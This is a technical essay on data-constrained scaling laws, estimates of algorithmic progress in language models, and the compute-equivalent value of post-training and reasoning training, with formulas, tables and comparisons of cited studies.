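How much repeated reading helps decides whether the effective stock is nearer 100 trillion tokens or 300 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues did the early work on this. They found that up to about four passes through a dataset, or epochs, were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

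D̂ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra epochs and R* is a fitted constant. The first extra epoch adds almost as much as new text would, but each later one adds less, until D̂ levels off at U × (1 + R*). Villalobos and colleagues based their adjustment on this work. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* gave a more optimistic estimate. It assumed 20 epochs of 100 trillion tokens and 150 tokens per parameter, which gives a run of 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP.

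In this formula extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. Later experiments contradict this. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The older formula predicted losses that were too low when there were many epochs, and the error was worse for larger models. They returned to the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as fresh, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version the penalty is

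P × R × N/U

where P is a constant that depends on how the developer trains. The penalty rises with the number of extra epochs and with the size of the model relative to the text. To test this, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each formula recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The older one called for 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, while theirs called for 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. Their model did better, with a perplexity (another measure of prediction error) of 17.7 against 19.3.

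*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, September 2026) reports the newest measurements. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models of the same sizes trained only on fresh text, which let them measure the value of a repeated token directly. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. With about 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one at around five epochs. Some heavily repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a model trained on the same text only once.

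Their results also show that the old method has a best possible run when the amount of text is fixed. With 500 million distinct tokens, their fitted curves reach the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Within the range they tested, using a larger model or more epochs than this increases the loss. A real method can therefore reach its lowest loss at a finite size, whereas under the Chinchilla formula the loss keeps falling towards a floor. For a developer who keeps the same training recipe, the undefined range would start sooner than the tables above suggest.

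If this pattern held for 100 trillion distinct tokens, the best run would take around 10^29 FLOP. Repeated tokens would help training about half as much as fresh ones, so 5.5 epochs would be equivalent to about 325 trillion fresh tokens. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion, but it requires extrapolating from a dataset 200,000 times smaller.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) points to a much lower figure. It lets R* vary with the size of the model and the amount of text. In its experiments, with models of 14 to 600 million parameters, larger models gained less from repetition. For 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give an R* of about 4, so endlessly repeated text would be as useful as about five times as much unrepeated text. For 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, they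 give an R* of about 0.1, so endless repetition would make the 100 trillion tokens only as useful as about 110 trillion unrepeated ones.

By the simple formula, 325 trillion tokens support about 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP and 110 trillion about 3.6 × 10^27. The two papers disagree even within the range they tested. Qin and colleagues find that a repeated token loses value as text per parameter increases, while Chai and Xiong find that it gains value. Chai and Xiong think the difference comes from Qin and colleagues' method, which infers the value of a repeated token from a fitted law. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the fit produces a large error in the inferred amount of data. Direct measurement seems safer, but neither team tested a model near the size in question.

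### Better recipes and other data

A developer short of text would change its training recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much a better recipe could get out of a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text and began with standard practice, tuning the number of epochs for each model size. With this approach, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, and the best loss was about 3.75.

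They then increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and makes the model less likely to memorise its data. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss kept falling as models got larger, and the fitted curve approached 3.43. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models grew without limit.

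Kim and colleagues expressed these results as amounts of data. Standard practice would need 2.29 times as much text to match the limit of the recipe with stronger weight decay, and 5.17 times as much for the combined recipe. Both figures are extrapolations, but the corresponding figures for models they actually trained were 2.09 and 3.75. Their experiments went up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the trends suggested that the advantage would stay about the same with more text. If the 5.17-fold advantage held at 300 trillion tokens, it would raise the limit on compute about 27-fold, from 2.7 × 10^28 to 7 × 10^29 FLOP.

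Other 2026 results are similar. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent. Xu and colleagues used strong weight decay and also hid random tokens from the model during part of its training. They estimated that hiding tokens gave a further gain equivalent to having 1.3 times as much text.

These results show that the loss floor depends on the training recipe, so developers who run short of text can lower the best achievable loss by finding better recipes. A defender of compute-equivalent figures can argue that a conversion that looks undefined today may therefore have a value later. But the compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a developer has to add ensembling to the old method first, the result compares two improved methods.

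The line between scaling up an old method and changing it is not always clear. Hernandez and Brown allowed some tuning of the old method but nothing more clever. Stronger weight decay arguably counts as tuning, since every developer has to choose some value for it, and the usual value was a poor choice for scarce data. If so, part of the drop from 3.75 to 3.43 should be credited to the old method. Ensembling and hiding tokens are harder to describe as tuning. Anyone who reports a large multiplier therefore needs to state which of the old method's settings may be tuned and how much text it may use.

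New kinds of data raise the same difficulty. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion. Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 allows for these sources, repeated reading and uncertainty about quality, and estimates that there are between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Even at the top of that range, the old method would be unable to match some results. A model trained largely on video is also not just a larger text model, and nobody knows how well a token of video would replace a token of text in a scaling law fitted only to text.

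AI-written text could add far more. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. They found mixed evidence on training with such text, with clearer benefits in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Qin and colleagues had a small model paraphrase each document up to 16 times. The benefit of training on the paraphrases levelled off, as it did with repetition, and their fitted law implies that paraphrasing does almost nothing for models of 7 billion parameters or more. Their result applies only to paraphrases by one small model. Text from a much stronger model could help more, but it would also pass on some of that model's abilities, which were not available to the old method.

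The experiment by Kim and colleagues is a small, measured example of an undefined conversion. With 200 million tokens and standard practice, no increase in epochs or parameters that they tried brought the loss down to 3.43, so stronger weight decay had no defined compute-equivalent gain at that loss. It still had a data-equivalent gain of 2.29, because standard practice could reach the same loss with more text. Researchers can measure a data-equivalent gain as long as the experiment is small enough to leave some text unused. If it used the whole stock, the extra text would be as hypothetical as the extra compute.

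## Whether one multiplier holds at every scale

The faster methods improve, the sooner compute-equivalent figures outgrow the supply of text. The estimates of threefold and tenfold progress a year both apply one yearly factor to training runs of every size. Experiments since late 2025 suggest that the biggest gains grew with the size of the run. If so, a yearly factor partly reflects how fast developers were adding chips and has a definite value only at a specified scale.

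### How researchers arrive at a yearly factor

The threefold rate goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on the same few collections of text. Then they fitted the Chinchilla formula with one addition, the assumption that each parameter and each token becomes more useful at a steady exponential rate:

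L = A/(N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the growth rates for parameters and tokens. The fits usually left out the constant E, which the data could not determine. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In the preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

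Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues were wary of this number because their data showed no gain of even 10,000-fold, and because some innovations might help less in larger runs while others might help little in small ones. They also tried versions of the formula in which the exponents could change over time, which would make the gain depend on scale. These fitted about as well as the preferred version, so it was not possible to tell from the published record whether the multiplier was constant.

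Anson Ho was also first author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which replaced loss with a capability score built from 38 benchmarks and 179 models. It relates the score to compute by a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains from more compute with a fixed recipe, and b rises as recipes improve. Ho and his co-authors estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold progress a year. This estimate depends heavily on k. It is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone, because when k is lower, the same rise in b is equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

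The tenfold figure in Epoch AI's 2026 post is Ho's own judgement after reviewing the literature. He cites, among other cases, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that does much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test after about the same training compute, which implies two- to fivefold progress a year. He also shows that simple comparisons can be badly misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, progress over a year would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

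| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Formula fitted to the loss of 231 models | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Slope taken from Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Same paper | One slope for all models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Same paper | Regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Same paper | Later, cheaper models of similar capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |
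| Epoch AI | Judgement after a review | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Such estimates can agree by accident. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares three well-known figures that imply halving times of six to eight months and argues that they describe different things, since two concern the cost of training and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

### The selection problem

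These methods infer the value of compute from models that companies chose to train. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that these choices were not random. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If better methods make developers less dependent on huge datasets, the estimate is too high. Whitfill considers both plausible. In a simulation with true progress of 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and quality of method was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

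There is some evidence that the real estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put β, which describes how fast the loss falls with more text, at around 0.37, while the historical fit gave about 0.04. The exponential growth rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a β nine times too small would make that rate nine times too high. If this correction held for the whole estimate, threefold progress a year would become 1.13-fold, and the 22,000-fold gain would become threefold.

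Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Later experiments also make the full correction hard to accept. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han chose the compute themselves and found a 12-fold gain from newer text alone between 2019 and 2025. A rate of 1.13 a year would have produced about a twofold gain in that time.

### A gain that grows with the run

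Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and Transformers themselves. The LSTM was the leading design for language before the Transformer. It reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million. According to Epoch AI, the runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17.

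Gundlach and colleagues began by undoing later improvements to the Transformer one at a time. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and they gave less together than their separate results suggested. For example, four changes whose individual gains multiply to 3.55 produced a combined gain of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. The combined gain barely changed with scale.

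The step from LSTM to Transformer was different. To reach the loss that a Transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute. At the loss a Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the gap was 26-fold. A 2026 revision of the paper puts these gains at 7.9 and 29 and gives the fitted curves:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

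The Transformer's loss falls faster because its exponent is larger, so the gap in compute keeps widening. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the scale-up gain by about 2.4, a figure found by setting the two loss equations equal. The scale-down gain grows more slowly. The table gives both gains, calculated from the rounded constants above.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Scale-up: extra compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer run of this size | Scale-down: compute a Transformer saves in matching an LSTM run of this size |
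|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6-fold | 4-fold |
| 10^18 | 90-fold | 26-fold |
| 10^23 | 8,000-fold | 650-fold |

The bottom row is far outside the range of the experiments, and rounding in the LSTM's exponent alone could put the 8,000 anywhere from 5,000 to 13,000. But the two columns differ by more than a factor of ten in that row, though both describe the same pair of curves.

The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text only as C^0.27, whereas under the Chinchilla rule the two grow in proportion. Using the Chinchilla formula, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a developer who followed the older advice at 10^18 FLOP used 1.1 times as much compute as necessary. The factor rises to about 7 at 10^23 FLOP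 and 46 at 10^25, because the model grows faster than its training text.

This part of the paper is a calculation and involved no training. It relies on the rounded Chinchilla constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. It also assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, though nobody has established that they did so for many of the models. Ho and colleagues had estimated a two- to fourfold gain for the largest models of their time.

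### Two totals for the same progress

To get a total, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied these gains, allowed for overlap among small improvements, and included a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They then extended the result along the trend in notable models' training compute, which grew about 4.2-fold a year. The versions of the paper give different totals because they stop at different years and use different fits.

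| Version | Period | Total gain over an LSTM | LSTM to Transformer | Better division of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | to 2025, at around 10^23 FLOP | 21,400 | 846 | nearly 10 |
| November 2025 | 2012 to 2023 | 6,930 | 2,700 for both changes together | |
| 2026 revision | to 2023 | 3,360 | 352 | 3.7 |

Forethought estimated that the innovations behind the largest of these totals, 21,400, would have produced a gain of about 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. On this account, the remaining factor of about 140 came from using the same inventions in larger runs. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the frontier and every 13 months at the fixed scale. The revised curves give a similar fixed-scale gain of 180-fold, combining 90-fold from the Transformer with twofold from mixture-of-experts. Even the slower rate depends on the Transformer, because the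 other gains measured at 10^18 FLOP come to less than threefold in eight years.

The yearly rate also depends on the starting date. A 21,400-fold gain is 3.5-fold a year if it is spread over the eight years from 2017. Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012, when an LSTM like theirs was already available, and get 2.23-fold a year. They compare their gain over eleven years with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found over nine, and conclude that their innovations explain all but a factor of 3.18 of it. Over eleven years, the rate they attribute to the earlier study would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 13 for better data and everything else they did not test.

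The choice of reference method can determine whether measured progress occurs at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year on a growing budget and invents nothing. The developer's methods improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but show a constant twofold gain when measured against an ordinary Transformer. An effective compute figure is therefore incomplete without both the reference method and the scale of the comparison. Because this measured progress comes from larger training runs, a cap on their size would also limit it.

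### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

Ho's post for Epoch AI tests the tenfold rate on two models released almost six years apart, OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Over six years, that rate gives a millionfold gain. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Matching it with GPT-2's methods would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP and, at 20 tokens per parameter, 11 times the estimated stock of text. The shortage is far worse if those methods include how GPT-2's training text was chosen. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and an open copy of that collection holds only about 9 billion tokens.

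The scale-down figure for GPT-2 is much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a 700-fold gain over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Either methods have improved far more at DeepSeek-V3's scale than at GPT-2's, or tenfold a year overstates progress for this pair, or the tenfold rate includes abilities that loss does not measure.

The LSTM experiments can't account for the gap, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. The correction to Kaplan's advice could account for part of it, if we assume that GPT-2's methods include that advice, which was published a year later. Under Gundlach and colleagues' equation, a run that followed Kaplan's advice would need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP to match a run that used DeepSeek-V3's compute and divided it well between parameters and data. That is a 460-fold gain. Multiplying it by 1.33 for the smaller changes and 2 for mixture-of-experts gives about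 1,200, which is still some 800 times smaller than a million.

Better data is the most likely explanation for the rest. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress comes from better data, although he saw signs that new architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by AI and aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI adds the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, on which some of the gain depends.

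Including Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from newer text brings the total to about 14,000, or roughly fivefold a year. This is within Ho's range of 2 to 50 but well below his central guess. Post-training might supply the remaining factor of 70, but that factor may not exist, and Ho is not convinced that the numbers add up.

### How much weight the small experiments can bear

The total of 21,400 is extrapolated from runs below 10^18 FLOP to runs of around 10^23 FLOP. Even the 26-fold gain seems to depend partly on a fitted line, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the Transformer in that comparison, and none of the LSTM runs was that large.

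The result is sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25 per cent in either direction in the 2026 revision, while holding the curves to their measured values at 10^16 FLOP, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between them and Transformers. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which may have made the gap too small, since Transformers tend to have a greater advantage on longer texts.

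They also tested few innovations and no differences in data. The twofold gain for mixture-of-experts comes from earlier literature and is the same at every scale. Forethought cites two later studies that found much larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other, and in both the gain grows with compute. Other improvements become less useful with scale. Forethought also cites work in which filtering the training data helped small runs but became counterproductive with enough compute. Nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute. That gain seems likely to be larger in larger models, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until a model sometimes succeeds.

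There is good evidence that no single multiplier describes the change from LSTMs to Transformers, but much less evidence about the changes since 2017. In the same experiments, a modern Transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.093, and one with the later improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089. The multipliers for most of the changes researchers now argue about may therefore be nearly constant across scales. Mixture-of-experts is the main reason to doubt this.

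### An experiment that would settle it

A larger test of the LSTM result would take little compute. The final experiments in the revised paper took three days on eight V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Someone could train a well-tuned LSTM with 10^21 FLOP and look for the smallest Transformer run that matches it. The LSTM run would take one H100 about 12 days at full speed, and longer in practice because an LSTM has to process its tokens in order. The fitted curves predict that the Transformer would need about 180 times less compute, but the difference would be closer to 30-fold if the gain stopped growing where the measurements end.

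For the methods that matter now, the experiment would train old and new model designs on both old and new text, as Patel and Han did. They compared GPT-2 with OLMo-2, a recent open model, and Reddit-linked pages with UltraFineWeb, a much larger filtered collection, but only up to 10^19 FLOP. A fuller version would continue to at least 10^22 FLOP and retune every combination at every scale, so that poor settings for the old method don't exaggerate the new one's gains. It would measure loss on common test texts as well as benchmark scores, and test the improvements both separately and together. Because the researchers would assign the compute, Whitfill's objection would not apply. If the gains stayed constant over those three orders of magnitude, a single multiplier would be a fair summary over at least that range. If they rose or fell, researchers would have to publish the gain as a curve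 and say where on it a given training run lies.

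## Whether more pre-training could match what post-training adds

An experiment of that kind would measure progress in pre-training, but many recent gains have come from post-training. These gains are harder to convert into an equivalent amount of compute, because a model trained only to predict text might never reach some scores, even with unlimited chips and text.

### How Davidson and colleagues measured enhancements

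In 2023 Davidson and colleagues collected published results on five kinds of post-training enhancement: giving the model tools such as a web browser, changing the prompt (for instance, to ask for step-by-step reasoning), using scaffolding to divide up a task, picking the best of many answers, and generating better data for fine-tuning. Where they could, they set a lower bound on the gain in the same way as for Toolformer, by finding a larger, unenhanced model that did worse than the enhanced one.

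One of their cases is a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on mathematical word problems. A version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict which were correct. For each new problem, the original model generated 100 candidate solutions, and the one the copy rated highest was used as the answer. Together, the two models beat a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned to answer directly.

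All the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26 and concluded that the gain was more than 26. Their ratio fits a more exact size of 6.7 billion parameters for the small model. Fine-tuning the copy took about 150 million tokens, or 0.05 per cent of the number used in the original training.

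The bound is weaker than it looks. The large GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which would have been harder to beat. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem in another of their comparisons. The small model also used about 200 times its usual compute on each problem, because it wrote and rated 100 solutions. That is nearly eight times what the large model used for a single answer, and the gain of 26 is not adjusted for this.

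The table gives an example of each kind of enhancement.

| Enhancement | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | Facts, mathematics, dates | more than 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Step-by-step prompting | Several reasoning tests | more than 9 | none | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent program (scaffolding) | Programming | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |
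| Choosing among 100 solutions | Mathematical word problems | more than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on self-written puzzles (data) | Programming | more than 22 | 0.04% | unchanged |

Most of the gains were between 5 and 30 on the relevant benchmarks, but some were much larger. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser and a way to choose among answers, had a gain of more than 220 on a test of truthfulness. Minerva, which Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, had a gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests when it also took a majority vote among its answers. InstructGPT had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions.

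In the InstructGPT comparison, fine-tuning on examples helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and training on human preferences then helped more than a 130-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues multiplied these figures to get 3,900, but no two models in the comparison differed by nearly that much in compute. They also warned that the result was too optimistic because the test measured exactly what the training had optimised. InstructGPT showed no gain on many other language tests. In general, Davidson and colleagues expected combined enhancements to be worth much less than the product of their separate gains.

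### What they assumed when no larger model existed

To get an estimate instead of a lower bound, Davidson and colleagues had to assume how scores rise with compute. They preferred to fit a straight line to scores from at least three model sizes, plotted against the logarithm of compute, and extend it, but sometimes they had only two sizes. In one experiment, a model scored 52 per cent and another with about 200 times its pre-training compute scored 72 per cent. A better way of training the verifier added 8 points, so they estimated that it was equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. This assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

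The method estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 million times for Minerva on one mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Minerva, a gain of that size would imply a pre-training run of about 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, more than the 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP that the estimated stock of text supports.

The line can also slope downward. On a set of algebra questions called Aqua, a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion. Step-by-step prompting improved the smaller model's accuracy, but because of the downward slope, this improvement converted to a compute-equivalent gain of 0.05, the same as removing 95 per cent of the training compute. Davidson and colleagues called the figure meaningless. On seven other tests of the same models, the compute-equivalent gain from the prompting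 was between 1.2 and 2.

They gave no compute-equivalent figure for some agents. Scaffolding, the software surrounding a model, had enabled GPT-4 to play Minecraft for long periods and to plan and carry out chemical syntheses with laboratory equipment. No language model of any size could do these things without scaffolding, so they suggested comparing one agent design with another instead.

Eli and Joel later worked with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI to try to estimate how quickly post-training enhancements improve. They concluded that the existing data was insufficient and that experiments were needed.

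### The jump from GPT-4o to o1

Reasoning training made the question more pressing because it improved results on so many tests. In this kind of post-training, a model practises writing out long chains of reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that lead to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known example. In a joint 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared it with GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on.

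| Test | GPT-4o | o1 (high setting) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science, multiple choice) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (hard high-school competition problems) | 50% | 95% |

They estimated that the reasoning training took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. They thought that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. This fits the scaling laws. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, 10 per cent more compute lowers the loss by about half a per cent.

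The article also cites R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 per cent to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps used about a fifth as much compute as the original pre-training.

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. By 2025, according to the article, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast once it takes up most of the budget, but because of this growth, post-training may now use too much compute to leave out of a comparison.

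Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) converted benchmark scores into pre-training compute. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, read off the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the result was about 9. Across several tests and models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch's central estimate was 10, with a range from 1 to 100. About a tenth of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no improvement, and guessing where a photograph was taken was among the tasks that barely benefited.

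This method gives a finite answer for any score below the top of the curve, whether or not text prediction could ever reach that score. Suppose the curve is logistic, running from 0 to 100 per cent, and nine times GPT-4o's compute raises the score from 48 to 77 per cent. The same curve then reaches 95 per cent at about 170 times GPT-4o's compute and 99 per cent at about 2,900 times. If models trained only on text levelled off at 80 per cent, we could not tell from the fit.

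Epoch AI noted that at very large gains the implied run becomes "a purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text for it. A ninefold gain doesn't have that problem. Davidson and colleagues used an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and if GPT-4o took about as much, the implied run would be 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 is close to a test case, because it had no reasoning training and probably used more training compute than o1. On AidanBench, a test of creative answers to open-ended questions, o1 and even the smaller o3-mini did better than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model.

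### Thinking time

Reasoning models also write much more before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from extra compute when they are used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with its "extended thinking" switched off. Switching it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20, for a total increase of 20 to 60 times. The exchange rate in the economic model *GATE* would make that increase in compute per answer equivalent to 4 to 60 times as much training compute. Longer thinking could therefore account for much or all of a tenfold gain.

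Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of training from that of thinking time by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would mean about 3.2-fold from each. This split probably overstates training's contribution, because even without extended thinking the model wrote longer answers than its predecessor. The two effects are also not independent, since a model without reasoning training would probably make poor use of a longer answer.

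The same problem affects models that use tools. The joint article notes that OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools than without them, although its training compute is the same in both cases. To isolate the effect of training, an experimenter would have to give the old model the same tools as the new one and as much compute per question, for example by letting the old model try each problem many times.

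### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Researchers test what a model could do before reinforcement learning by measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but leaves pass@64 unchanged, the model could already find the solutions and now finds them more reliably. Researchers call this elicitation or sharpening.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps the same chassis and engine but makes the car much faster by improving everything else. In one example, a second round of post-training on the open model OLMoE raised its average score from 35 to 48 with almost the same pre-training. The article accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, but argues that drawing out existing ones is far more efficient.

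*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for elicitation in small models. The researchers took 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and let the original model try each problem 64 times. It solved 23.5 per cent at the first attempt, 60 per cent within four attempts and all 29 within 64.

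They also found that much of the early improvement was in formatting. In another model of the same size, which was scored on answers that were both correct and in the required format, a short period of reinforcement learning raised the score from 5 to 17.5 per cent. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. By adjusting a few internal signals related to layout, they raised the original model's score to 19.2 per cent without reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers in any format rose clearly, from 30 to 41 per cent, only after they continued training for 2,000 more steps.

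Even less intervention may be enough to recover much of what reinforcement learning adds. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a pre-trained model's response can bring its performance close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites Qwen3, a Chinese open model, for which starting the response with "Alright" recovers much of the gain.

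One developer cancelled a longer training run because of a similar result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test on 30 problems with 64 attempts each. The original model solved 20, and the version with reinforcement learning solved 19, including none of the ten that the original had failed. The test was small, and the team did not try ProRL, a different recipe with more steps and more varied tasks. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that it can train a model to solve problems that the original model failed even with extensive sampling.

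Controlled experiments explain some of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models only on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. The pre-training problems needed 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose too. It also rose on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model had almost never solved. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which matters because a model can get many final answers right by luck in 128 attempts.

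Reinforcement learning still depended on what the model had seen in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could transfer its skills to problems set in an unfamiliar context, such as a school instead of a zoo. The transfer failed when at most 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data came from that context, but worked when 1 per cent did, even though those examples were all of the simplest kind.

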